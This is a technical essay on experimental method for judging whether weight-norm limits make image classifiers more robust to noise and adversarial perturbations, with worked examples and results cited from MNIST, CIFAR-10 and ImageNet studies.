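Some papers report the generalisation gap as a difference in loss, which is misleading when the networks being compared have different weight norms. Suppose a two-class network gives a margin of 10 to every training image and to 98% of test images, and a margin of −10 to the other 2% of test images. The gap in cross-entropy loss is 0.20. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces it to 0.02, although the predictions don't change and the accuracy gap is still 2 points. A norm limit that only shrank the logits would therefore appear to remove most of the overfitting.

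Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, trained networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10 until all of them classified every training image correctly. The networks' training losses had no apparent relation to their test losses. After they divided each layer's weights by their norm, which left the predictions unchanged, the two losses fell almost exactly on a straight line. Because differences in scale can hide such a relationship, an experimenter who wants to compare losses should first put the networks on a common scale, for instance by multiplying each network's logits by a constant that makes their average size equal.

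Rescaling after training also tests whether the size of the weights matters in itself. Rescaling a plain ReLU network without normalisation layers can bring its weights within the bounded network's limits without changing its predictions, so its accuracy on noisy images stays at 80%. If the bounded network scores 86%, the limit must have changed what the network learned. An advantage that appears only in loss, confidence or a scale-sensitive attack, and disappears when the two networks' logits have the same scale, is not a gain in robustness.

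### Matching clean accuracy

A network that recognises clean digits better will usually recognise noisy digits better too. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call clean accuracy a confounder for this reason in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% when the test images change, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the changed images, but it loses 14 points compared with the first model's 5.

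Published comparisons of norm constraints often have this problem. *Convolutional Normalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022), for example, compared ConvNorm with four other methods on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training for all five. ConvNorm rescales the filters of a convolutional layer so that each output channel has a spectral norm of 1. It had the highest accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (44.75%, against 44.47% for spectral normalisation), but it also had the highest accuracy on clean images (83.23%, against 82.52%). The five methods ranked in the same order on clean images as under attack. ConvNorm's lead over spectral normalisation was smaller under attack than on clean images, so these figures are no evidence that it made the network less sensitive.

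To match clean accuracy, the experimenter can train both kinds of network at the same range of widths, plot noisy accuracy against clean accuracy, and compare the two curves where clean accuracy is equal. Stopping the more accurate network early would also match the accuracies, but the networks would then differ in training length. If the bounded network does better under noise at equal clean accuracy, better recognition of digits in general cannot explain the gain. Other differences between the networks could still explain it, such as the different optimisers in the matched comparison by Newhouse and colleagues.

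When exact matching is impractical, a useful check is to plot accuracy against attack strength. If the bounded network starts 3 points ahead on clean images and stays about 3 points ahead as the attack gets stronger, the bound has mainly raised accuracy. If the two networks start level and the bounded one then loses accuracy more slowly, the bound has reduced sensitivity. Galloway and colleagues attacked a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay. For attacks below 16/255, the network with decay was usually 3 to 6 points more accurate, but the two curves had similar slopes, which looks more like a general gain in accuracy than a slower decline. Above 16/255, the network without decay did better, though accuracy was already down to about 15%.

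### Accuracy among images first classified correctly

Another way to adjust for clean accuracy is to leave out the images that a network misclassifies before any disturbance. For an attack, this means dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, because the attacker may choose to change nothing, so every image that counts towards robust accuracy must also be correct when clean. A network with 80% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy keeps 60/80 = 75% of its correct answers. For noise, the program has to check each image separately, because noise sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

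This measure favours networks that get only easy images right. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 test images are easy and the rest are hard. Network P gets only the easy ones right, and network Q gets all 10,000 right. Under noise, both networks keep 95% of their correct answers on easy images, and Q keeps 30% of its correct answers on hard ones. P therefore keeps 95% overall, and Q keeps 88.5%. P looks more robust, although the two networks perform equally on easy images and Q gets 300 more images right under noise.

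We can remove this bias by scoring both networks only on images that both classify correctly when clean, which here gives 95% for each. But this also leaves out the images on which the networks differ, most of which are probably hard, so the result should appear alongside accuracy on the full test set. Galloway and colleagues kept initially misclassified images in one of their attack tests, even though this put their less accurate network at a disadvantage.

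Some experiments instead measure consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest internal values of a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 to zero. This reduced clean accuracy from 71.9% to 59.4%, so they measured consistency, because robust accuracy would have reflected both worse recognition of clean images and less stable predictions under attack. Consistency fell from 39.8% to 21.9%, but only to 38.8% when they zeroed four random values instead. Neither consistency nor the stability measure that Alfadly and colleagues used under noise can replace accuracy, because both also reward a network that always gives the same answer.

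### Effective robustness

Matching two networks uses only one or two points. Taori and colleagues instead use many ordinary models to predict how well a model with a given clean accuracy should do on altered images. They define effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on altered images − accuracy predicted from clean accuracy.

A positive value means that the model does better than its clean accuracy predicts. The prediction comes from a line fitted only to 78 ImageNet networks without any special robustness method. The fit must also exclude bounded networks, or the prediction will include part of the effect being measured.

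The line fits better after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit, which converts a percentage to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 80% becomes 0.84, 98.0% becomes 2.05 and 98.4% becomes 2.14.

In the MNIST example, suppose the plain network lies exactly on the line and the line has a slope of 1. The bounded network's extra 0.4 points of clean accuracy raise its predicted noisy accuracy from 80% to 82.4%. It actually scores 86%, so its effective robustness is 3.6 points. If the slope were 2, the prediction would be 84.7% and the effective robustness only 1.3 points. One plain network is not enough to determine the slope, so the experimenter needs several whose clean accuracies cover the range of interest. Their scatter around the line shows how large an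 effective robustness could arise by chance.

Effective robustness can be positive even when a method lowers accuracy on altered images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on altered images, which is 6 points in the MNIST example. They tested ImageNet networks on neighbouring video frames that look almost the same to people. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but those with the ResNet-50 architecture had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than expected between frames, but their accuracy was so much lower to begin with that they still classified fewer frames correctly. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

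The prediction works only if clean accuracy and accuracy on altered images are closely related. Miller and colleagues, who trained more than 3,000 models, found an almost perfect linear relationship between clean accuracy and accuracy on several new test sets and on images with artificial fog. Changing the regularisation, the training length or the number of training images moved models along the line but not off it. If norm limits behave likewise, they will raise accuracy on those images only as much as the gain in clean accuracy predicts.

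Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 was one of the exceptions. Since the MNIST example uses the same kind of noise, an experimenter should check that the plain networks lie close to a line before calculating effective robustness from that line. In another exception, tumour-tissue classifiers that were 95% accurate on images from familiar hospitals were anywhere from about 50% to 95% accurate on images from a new one, so a single predicted value would mean little.

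*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the relation, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse on altered data. An upward-sloping line taken from another data set would then overstate how well these models should do on altered data and make their effective robustness look too low.

### Other regularisers, several limits and several training sets

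If the norm limit works by reducing overfitting, other methods that reduce overfitting should produce a similar gain. The comparison should therefore include plain networks with early stopping, dropout and data augmentation. Early stopping keeps the weights from the point in training with the highest accuracy on held-out images. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero at each training step, and augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, such as slightly shifted digits. The augmentation should not include Gaussian noise, since the noise-trained network is a separate baseline.

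Suppose a norm limit raises accuracy on noisy images from 80% to 86%. If tuned dropout does the same, the benefit is real but not specific to norm limits. If the best alternative reaches only 82%, ordinary regularisation does not explain the other 4 points. This conclusion holds only if each method gets the same number of trials and the experimenter chooses the best setting of each by the same measure on the same held-out images. Trying 20 norm limits and one dropout rate would favour the norm limit, as would choosing the norm limit by accuracy on noisy images and the dropout rate by accuracy on clean ones.

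Researchers should report results for every constraint limit they try, not just the best one. Liang and Huang trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with four settings of each constraint method and attacked it with AutoAttack, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 1/255. The unconstrained network had 37.0% robust accuracy. Clipping singular values at 1.5 raised this to 43.2%, but clipping at 0.5 lowered it to 35.2%. Testing only one of these limits could therefore have shown either a gain or a loss.

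In their results for weight decay, clean accuracy and robustness also moved in opposite directions. The strongest setting, 0.01, raised clean accuracy from 93.2% to 94.3% but lowered robust accuracy from 37.0% to 28.2%. Better generalisation on clean images therefore need not improve robustness. All the networks trained for 120 epochs with the same optimiser and initial learning rate, so those settings do not explain the difference.

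A stronger limit can also improve resistance to one attack while reducing resistance to others. When Galloway and colleagues raised the penalty on the absolute values of the weights in their linear digit classifier about tenfold, error under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 43% to 25%. They doubted that this made the classifier more robust in general and warned that one such score is uninformative on its own. A series of limits is therefore more useful if the experimenter tests the classifier trained under each one against several kinds of disturbance.

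Changing the number of training images also tests the overfitting explanation. Networks normally overfit less with more data, so a benefit due only to reduced overfitting should shrink as the training set grows. If the limit adds 10 points of noisy accuracy with 1,000 MNIST images but only 0.5 with 60,000, reduced overfitting is the likely explanation. If it adds about 6 points at every size while the plain network's noisy gap shrinks, something else must contribute. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNorm networks on as few as 4,500 images but measured only clean accuracy in that test, so the results cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

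The number of training steps should stay the same at every training set size. With batches of 100, an epoch takes 10 steps for 1,000 images and 600 steps for 60,000, so a fixed number of epochs would give the larger set 60 times as many steps.

The experiment should also control for the size of the initial weights. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, networks that started from larger random weights had worse test accuracy, although all of them classified every training image correctly. A hard limit that takes effect at the first step shrinks large initial weights, so part of its benefit may come from starting with smaller weights. The experimenter can check this by shrinking a plain network's initial weights to the same limit and then training it without the constraint.

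### Why the stopping time matters

Robustness can change long after clean accuracy has settled. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation and attacked it with PGD throughout training. Its robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost reached its clean accuracy after 200,000. With batches of 256 images, that would be about 50 and 1,000 epochs. A 120-epoch run, like those of Liang and Huang, could therefore end while robustness was still changing.

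They saw the same delay in a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, where robust accuracy also began to rise after about 10,000 steps. With batches of 200 images, the network had by then seen each training image about 2,000 times. They call the effect delayed robustness.

Their explanation concerns how a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions. The network computes a linear function within each region, and the function changes at the borders. The researchers counted how many borders crossed a small neighbourhood of each image. This number fell late in training, as the borders moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) provides some theoretical support by proving that a related measure of border density gives an upper bound on how much the network's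 output varies across the data. It also bounds this density in terms of how large the weights must be to represent the function, which links small weights to smoother behaviour near the images. But the theory does not predict when in training a norm limit would produce this smoothness.

Accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence that robustness rises late in training, because logits tend to grow during long training and large logits can weaken the attack. Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack instead and still found a late rise on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small set of photographs.

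This makes a purely numerical explanation unlikely, but the attacks were weak. The perturbation limit was 0.03 for MNIST and only 0.0025 for the photographs, which is less than one grey level. The researchers ran the gradient attacks for 10 steps with five restarts, whereas AutoAttack's Auto-PGD normally runs for 100 steps. Their results therefore support a late rise in robustness to very small perturbations, but don't show how much of the rise that Humayun and colleagues measured at limits up to 0.20 would survive a stronger attack.

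A norm constraint may change when robustness rises during training, which complicates comparisons between networks trained with and without one. Humayun and colleagues found that increasing weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed the rise in an MNIST network. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, weight decay delayed or hastened the movement of the borders, depending on its strength. Adding batch normalisation prevented the rise in robustness or greatly delayed it. They did not test hard norm limits, which could either delay or hasten the rise.

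Suppose a plain network and a norm-constrained one both eventually reach 60% robust accuracy, the plain one after 30,000 steps and the constrained one after 90,000. Comparing them at 30,000 steps would suggest that the constraint harms robustness, even though the difference disappears by 90,000. If the constraint instead made robust accuracy rise faster, an early comparison would suggest that it adds robustness, when the plain network would have gained the same robustness with more training.

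Both networks must therefore train for the same number of steps, but that is not enough. The experimenter should save the weights at widely spaced points, such as 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 steps, and plot clean, noisy and robust accuracy at each. If the curves are still rising at the end, the comparison shows only which network was ahead at that point. Humayun and colleagues also found that larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training images all made robustness appear sooner, so these must be the same for both networks. If the networks use batch normalisation, the experimenter must also tune the learning rate separately for each.

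Delayed robustness also complicates using early stopping as a control. If training stops when clean accuracy on held-out images levels off, the plain network may stop before its robustness has begun to rise. If the bounded network then trains for longer, part of its advantage may come from the extra steps. The results should therefore include the plain network both at its early-stopping point and after as many training steps as the bounded network.

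## Which datasets to use and what MNIST cannot show

MNIST images are unusually simple. Most pixels are nearly black or white, each digit is centered, and the background is empty. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) points out that the average training image of a digit predicts most of the pixels in any new image of that digit, which is why even a linear classifier does well.

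Networks trained on MNIST come to depend on its regularities, such as the centring of the digits. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) moved the test digits away from the centre, and the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 99.2% to 56.3%. A norm limit may likewise improve accuracy on noisy or attacked digits in a way that works only for images like MNIST's.

### How a simple filter removes noise

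Suppose we add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 to a black pixel (value 0), and a filter then turns every value above 0.5 white. The threshold is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 standard deviations away, so the pixel turns white about 4.8% of the time. A background of 600 black pixels would contain about 29 white pixels after filtering.

If the filter first averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 0.3/√9 = 0.1. The threshold is then five standard deviations away, so a pixel surrounded by black has about a 3 in 10 million chance of crossing it. With 600 such pixels per image, fewer than two specks would remain across all 10,000 test images. Clipping the noisy pixels at 0 raises the averages a little, but the probability is still no more than about one in a million.

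The averaging would erase a line one pixel wide, because a pixel on it averages only 3/9 = 0.33. A pixel on a line two pixels wide averages 6/9 = 0.67, so that line would remain.

A convolutional network can learn this filter easily. The averaging kernel has a norm of about 1, so even a tight norm limit allows it. A bounded network could therefore gain several points of accuracy on noisy MNIST images by learning to blur and threshold. In a photograph, blurring removes fine detail along with the noise, and thresholding can't restore the original pixels because they take many values between 0 and 1.

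### Thresholding as a defence

Thresholding also blocks many ℓ∞ attacks. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.3, a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 undoes both changes.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed this effect with two kinds of artificial data, one in which every pixel is −1 or 1 and one in which pixels vary continuously around an average for each class. They chose the settings so that one labelled example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for clean data of either kind. With two-valued pixels, one example is also enough for robustness to any ℓ∞ attack below 1, provided the classifier thresholds its input first. With continuous pixels, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number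 of pixels, whatever the learning method.

Replacing the first layer of a convolutional network with a fixed thresholding layer let the network become robust on MNIST with far fewer training images. Even without adversarial training, it came close to the best published robustness of the time at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested how well thresholding, which rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, protects against different attacks. They compared an ordinary convolutional network, the same kind of network with thresholded images, a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the adversarially trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They also tested their own model, which learns what each digit looks like and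 picks the digit that best explains the image.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2 attack, ε = 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Network with rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% | 53% | 34% |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Model of each digit | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |

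Rounding the pixels raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from 0% to 64% but gave no protection against the ℓ2 attack. An ℓ2 limit of 1.5 lets an attacker raise nine black pixels to the rounding threshold of 0.5, since 9 × 0.5² = 1.5². The adversarially trained network performed best under the ℓ∞ attack but worst when the attacker could change 12 pixels freely. Its accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack fell from 88% at ε = 0.3, the limit it was optimised for, to about 50% at ε = 0.34.

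If a norm limit improves ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST, the experimenter should therefore check whether the network has learned to threshold, for example by retraining it on digits with more grey pixels. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, made such digits by blurring each image and keeping the larger of the original and blurred values at each pixel, which surrounds the strokes with grey. They also made the opposite variant by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1. A network trained for certified robustness on the rounded digits had a proven error rate of at most 3.0% under attack. On the original MNIST, the proven bound with the same method was 37.7%, although the two sets of digits look almost identical.

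### Little room to observe overfitting

A typical MNIST network has such a small generalisation gap that even eliminating overfitting would barely change its clean accuracy. Mu and Gilmer's ordinary network scored 99.22% on the 10,000 test images, so its gap was at most 0.78 points, or 78 images. A norm limit that halved the gap without lowering training accuracy would correct at most 39 images.

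Other small datasets leave more room for improvement than MNIST. In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, networks without regularisation misclassified 5.6% of test images on KMNIST, 9.7% on Fashion-MNIST and 11.4% on CIFAR-10. Training on a small part of MNIST also leaves more room for improvement.

The difference is even larger under attack. When Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training on MNIST, the network reached about 90% robust accuracy on test images, only slightly below its robust accuracy on training images. On CIFAR-10, the network resisted attacks on almost all training images but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images, a gap of about 50 points. If a norm limit works by reducing this kind of overfitting, a full-size MNIST experiment could easily fail to show the benefit.

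### Why the same ε means different things

The distance between classes limits how large an attack any classifier can resist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels in several datasets. It was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.212 for CIFAR-10 and 0.094 for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They excluded three duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN before measuring.

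If two CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 0.212 apart, an attacker with ε = 0.106 can turn both into the image halfway between them, and no classifier can label that image correctly for both. The usual MNIST limit of 0.3 is almost three times as large. It would also ruin many ordinary photographs, because an attacker could turn any photograph whose pixels all lie between 0.2 and 0.8 into a uniform grey. An MNIST digit would still have strokes of about 0.7 on a background of at most 0.3, so people could read it.

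These distances also affect how steep a classifier must be. Like Liang and Huang, Yang and colleagues show that well-separated classes allow a perfectly robust classifier, but they also bound its steepness. If different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier resists every attack of size up to r with scores that change by at most 1/r per unit of distance. With the measured ℓ∞ distances, 1/r is 2.7 for MNIST and 9.4 for CIFAR-10. A Lipschitz limit that does not reduce accuracy on MNIST may therefore be too tight for CIFAR-10. However, building the classifier in the proof requires knowing every possible image of each class.

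The comparison changes with ℓ2 distance, which is the natural measure for a spectral limit. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports smallest ℓ2 distances between classes of 3.03 for MNIST, 2.00 for Fashion-MNIST and 3.61 for CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images from each. By this measure, the closest classes are slightly further apart in CIFAR-10 than in MNIST, so this distance can't explain why CIFAR-10 is harder. Varied backgrounds and poses are a more likely reason.

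### Results that did not carry over

Several defences that worked on MNIST failed on photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) tested ten methods for detecting attacked images. The one that worked best on MNIST used a density estimate to flag images unlike the training data, but it was completely ineffective on CIFAR-10.

Fetaya and colleagues studied classifiers that estimate how likely an image is for each class and can reject images that look unlikely. An attack succeeded only if the classifier mislabeled the image without rejecting it. One attack, which searches along the path between two real images, never succeeded on MNIST within an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, but always succeeded on CIFAR-10 within a limit of only 33/255, or 0.13.

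They traced the difference to the images between two classes. When they gradually blended an image from one class into an image from another, the MNIST model accepted every intermediate image for only 0.5% of pairs, while the CIFAR-10 model did so for every pair. They then replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The new model still classified 98% of the digits correctly but, like the CIFAR-10 model, rated the blended images as likely. Empty backgrounds therefore appear to explain much of the success on MNIST.

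Mu and Gilmer found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on corrupted MNIST images, though they note that it greatly improves accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10. They applied 15 changes to the MNIST test set, including fog, blur, rotation and added lines. Their ordinary network averaged 91.2% (including the clean images), while three adversarially trained networks averaged only 79% to 81%. On brightened digits, the ordinary network scored 97.3% and the adversarially trained ones between 10% and 45%. Like Ford and colleagues, Mu and Gilmer blame learned thresholding, which fails when a change such as extra brightness moves the background across the threshold.

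Findings on CIFAR-10 also may not hold for larger photographs. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* that batch normalisation lowered accuracy under noise from 83.6% to 78.1% on SVHN and from 79% to 73% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it made little difference to accuracy under noise for two of four comparable networks and raised it by about four points or more for the other two. But batch normalisation lowered accuracy under PGD attack on all three datasets.

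These experiments show that success on MNIST is weak evidence about photographs, particularly when the method could have exploited black backgrounds or two-valued pixels. None of them tested a norm limit, so they don't show that its benefits would fail to carry over to photographs.

### Weight decay in modern training

Defazio (2025) writes in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* that much of the early work on weight decay "is not valid for modern problems". On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks usually train on each image many times, overfit, and end training with gradients close to zero. Large modern networks often train on each example only once or a few times, and their gradients stay large because the labels are noisy.

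He builds on van Laarhoven's finding that weight decay changes the effective learning rate of layers followed by normalisation. In such a layer, the ratio of the gradient's norm to the weights' norm settles near √(2λ/η), where λ is the decay coefficient and η the learning rate. With λ = 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the ratio is about 0.045. He measured ratios close to the predicted values in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a constant learning rate.

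Defazio makes the broader claim in his review of earlier work. He does not test it by comparing old and new training methods, and he does not measure robustness. Still, the argument is plausible for any benefit that comes from reduced overfitting, since a network that sees each example once has little opportunity to memorise it. The argument is less relevant to small image classifiers, which people still train for many epochs. An MNIST result may therefore be valid for those classifiers but be weak evidence about a large model trained in a single pass.

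### What the alternatives add

| Dataset | What it adds | What it costs or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Many grey levels and more errors to reduce, with the same image size as MNIST | Objects are still centred on a black background |
| KMNIST | More varied handwriting and more errors to reduce, with the same image size | Images are still pale strokes on black, so thresholding may still help |
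| MNIST-C | Fifteen kinds of corruption, with no need to retrain the network | Training still uses ordinary MNIST digits |
| SVHN | Digits in colour photographs, with more than 600,000 training images available | More computation, plus a few duplicates and unusable images |
| CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version | Varied objects, poses and backgrounds, and many published results for comparison | Larger networks, longer training and low-resolution images |
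| Restricted ImageNet | Detailed photographs, grouped into a few kinds of animal | About 49 times as many input values per image as CIFAR-10 at the usual size |

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used Restricted ImageNet because adversarial training on all of ImageNet required too much computation. SVHN requires less computation and contains the same ten digits as MNIST, so if a norm limit helps on MNIST but not on SVHN, the benefit probably depends on MNIST's simple pixels and backgrounds. According to *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020), the standard SVHN split has 73,257 training images and 26,032 test images. Its test set is larger than MNIST's, which makes small differences easier to detect.

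Anyone who uses MNIST-C should say which version, because at least two datasets share the name and scores on them are not comparable. *RECAP* (2026) tests a new kind of classifier on a version that includes snow and frost, which are not among Mu and Gilmer's 15 corruptions, and applies every corruption at five levels of severity.

For a modest budget, a reasonable minimum is MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with its corrupted version. On the first two, the experimenter can test many norm limits and repeat each run, then test only the plain network, the noise-trained network and a few of the limits on CIFAR-10. A claim about image classifiers in general should at least hold on CIFAR-10. If results differ between datasets, the experimenter should report them separately, whatever statistical test is used across datasets, because an average could hide the difference.

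MNIST is still the best dataset for finding mistakes. A network trains in minutes, so the experimenter can check that the norm limit takes effect, that the attack works and that the certified radius is correct before starting larger runs. It also suits experiments that need hundreds of networks or very long training. Clean accuracy on MNIST is close to its maximum, but Schott and colleagues show that accuracy under ℓ2 attack is not. Even a task with only two digit classes, such as the 3-versus-7 experiment by Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, can test a theory about linear classifiers.

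### Repeated use of one test set

Choosing a norm limit by its test accuracy makes the limit look better than it is. Suppose 20 networks all have a true accuracy of 98.2%. On 10,000 test images, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.25 points too high on average, which is more than half of the 0.4-point difference in the invented MNIST example. The real bias is usually smaller because networks tend to misclassify the same images.

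To avoid this bias, the experimenter can set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training images for choosing the limit, the learning rate and the stopping time, and evaluate on the test set only once, at the end. The corruptions used for tuning also need to be separate from those used for testing. When Mu and Gilmer trained their network on all 31 corruptions they considered, its average accuracy on the 15 in MNIST-C rose from 91.2% to 97.6%. When they left out the corruption being tested, it rose only to 92.6%. The experimenter can tune on the 16 corruptions that are not in MNIST-C and keep the other 15 for the final test.

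Researchers have also reused the same test sets for many years, and one careful experimenter can't undo that. Testing on new data can show whether the reuse matters. In their batch-normalisation study, Galloway and colleagues tested four networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of similar photographs. Clean accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points, which may be because the photographs are harder rather than because of reuse, but the networks ranked in the same order. This agrees with the almost linear relation that Miller and colleagues found between accuracy on original and new test sets, and suggests that reuse has not made comparisons of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 meaningless.

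The ranking of networks under noise was less stable. Without batch normalisation, a wide residual network scored lower than a smaller network on noisy CIFAR-10 images (69% against 79%) but higher on noisy CIFAR-10.1 images (68% against 66%). In both architectures, the version without batch normalisation was still more accurate than the version with it on noisy CIFAR-10.1 images. A norm limit can be checked in the same way by testing the bounded and plain versions of the same network on CIFAR-10.1, which requires no further training.

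## How to run the comparison and analyse the results

A small team can compare norm-constrained and plain training fairly with one graphics card. The most important decisions come before training starts, because an experimenter who picks the noise strength, norm limit or stopping point after seeing the test results can usually find a setting that makes the norm-constrained network look better.

### The protocol

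1. Write down the hypothesis, the primary outcome, the smallest effect of interest and the planned analysis, and save a dated copy.
2. Set aside 10,000 training images for validation, and leave the test set unopened.
3. Tune every arm (each training method in the comparison) on the validation images, with the same number of trials.
4. Fix the settings, the training length, the rule for choosing which saved weights to test, and the attack code.
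5. Train a pilot group of plain and bounded networks, measure how much the difference between them varies, and calculate how many runs the final comparison needs.
6. Train the final networks from new random seeds, using the same list of seeds in every arm. A seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator.
7. Check on validation images that the norm limit took effect and that the attacks work.
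8. Run the test once, and store the prediction for every image, noise draw and attack.
9. Carry out the planned analysis, and label any other finding as exploratory.

A usable hypothesis might be that a spectral limit raises CIFAR-10 accuracy under Gaussian noise by at least 2 points over an equally tuned plain network, averaged over σ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The 2 points are the smallest effect of interest, the smallest gain that would justify using the method. The team has to choose this number in advance, because with enough runs even a gain of 0.1 points becomes statistically significant.

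| Arm | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Plain network | Baseline |
| Weight decay | Shows whether a hard limit adds anything to the usual penalty |
| Norm limit, at several values | Tests the hypothesis |
| Dropout and shifted images | Shows whether another remedy for overfitting works as well |
| Training on noisy images | Shows how large a gain is achievable |
| Adversarial training, with and without the limit | Needed only for claims about attacks at the usual ε |

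The team should test each arm with and without batch normalisation and report the two sets of results separately, because a norm limit can act mainly through the learning rate only when batch normalisation is used.

### Fair tuning

The budget might be 20 random combinations of settings for each arm, always including the learning rate. The team then picks each arm's best trial by the primary outcome. If that trial lies at the edge of the search range, the range was too narrow and the team should widen it for that arm.

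The number of trials for each pairing of optimiser and constraint method matters more than the total for each optimiser. On CIFAR-10, Newhouse and colleagues ran 682 combinations with AdamW and 928 with Muon, which included two constraint methods they didn't try with AdamW. For weight decay, they ran both optimisers on the same 160 combinations of learning rate and decay strength.

The rule for choosing which saved weights to test can matter more than the training method being tested. Yan and colleagues trained a large network against two types of attack and tested it against three. At the checkpoint that did best on a small validation subset, the network classified 39.2% of images correctly under all three attacks when trained with Muon, and 36.5% when trained with plain gradient descent. At the end of training, the figures were 11.1% and 33.3%, which reverses the ranking. Yan and colleagues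 acknowledge that their selection procedure may introduce bias.

### Why results vary

Some variation comes from the choice of test images. If a network's true accuracy is 85%, its score on 10,000 random images has a standard error (the typical distance from the true value) of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 10,000) = 0.0036,

or about 0.36 percentage points. On 2,000 images, the number Newhouse and colleagues attacked, it would be 0.8 points.

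Retraining with a new seed changes the initial weights, the order of the training images and any random augmentation. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. Accuracy averaged 94.4% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. The top quarter of runs on one half of the test set scored only 0.02 points above average on the other half, so their advantage was mostly chance. Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by about 0.03 points between seeds.

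This reassuring result applies to clean images and long training. When Jordan tested 1,000 ImageNet networks on sketches, the estimated real variation between seeds was 0.26 points, compared with 0.03 on ordinary photographs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes models in several applications that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in stress tests because of arbitrary choices such as the seed.

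Accuracy on noisy images is a stress test of this kind. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results for eight seeds of one training method on ImageNet. Clean accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 68.5%, but accuracy on corrupted images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The paper calls this variation minimal. Every seed beat the baseline's 32.9%, but a single run could have shown a gain anywhere from 1.3 to 4.7 points.

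Certified accuracy can vary far more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds, then measured their certified accuracy with a verification program. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.007, the program certified 54% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, partly because Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%.

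More test images would not have removed this variation. Le and Cao used only 100 images, but networks that did well on the first 50 also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.96. The choice of ε made the spread look larger. The average certified share fell steeply, from 82% at ε = 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so a small difference in certified radius became a large difference in accuracy. A curve over ε, or the median certified radius, would be more stable.

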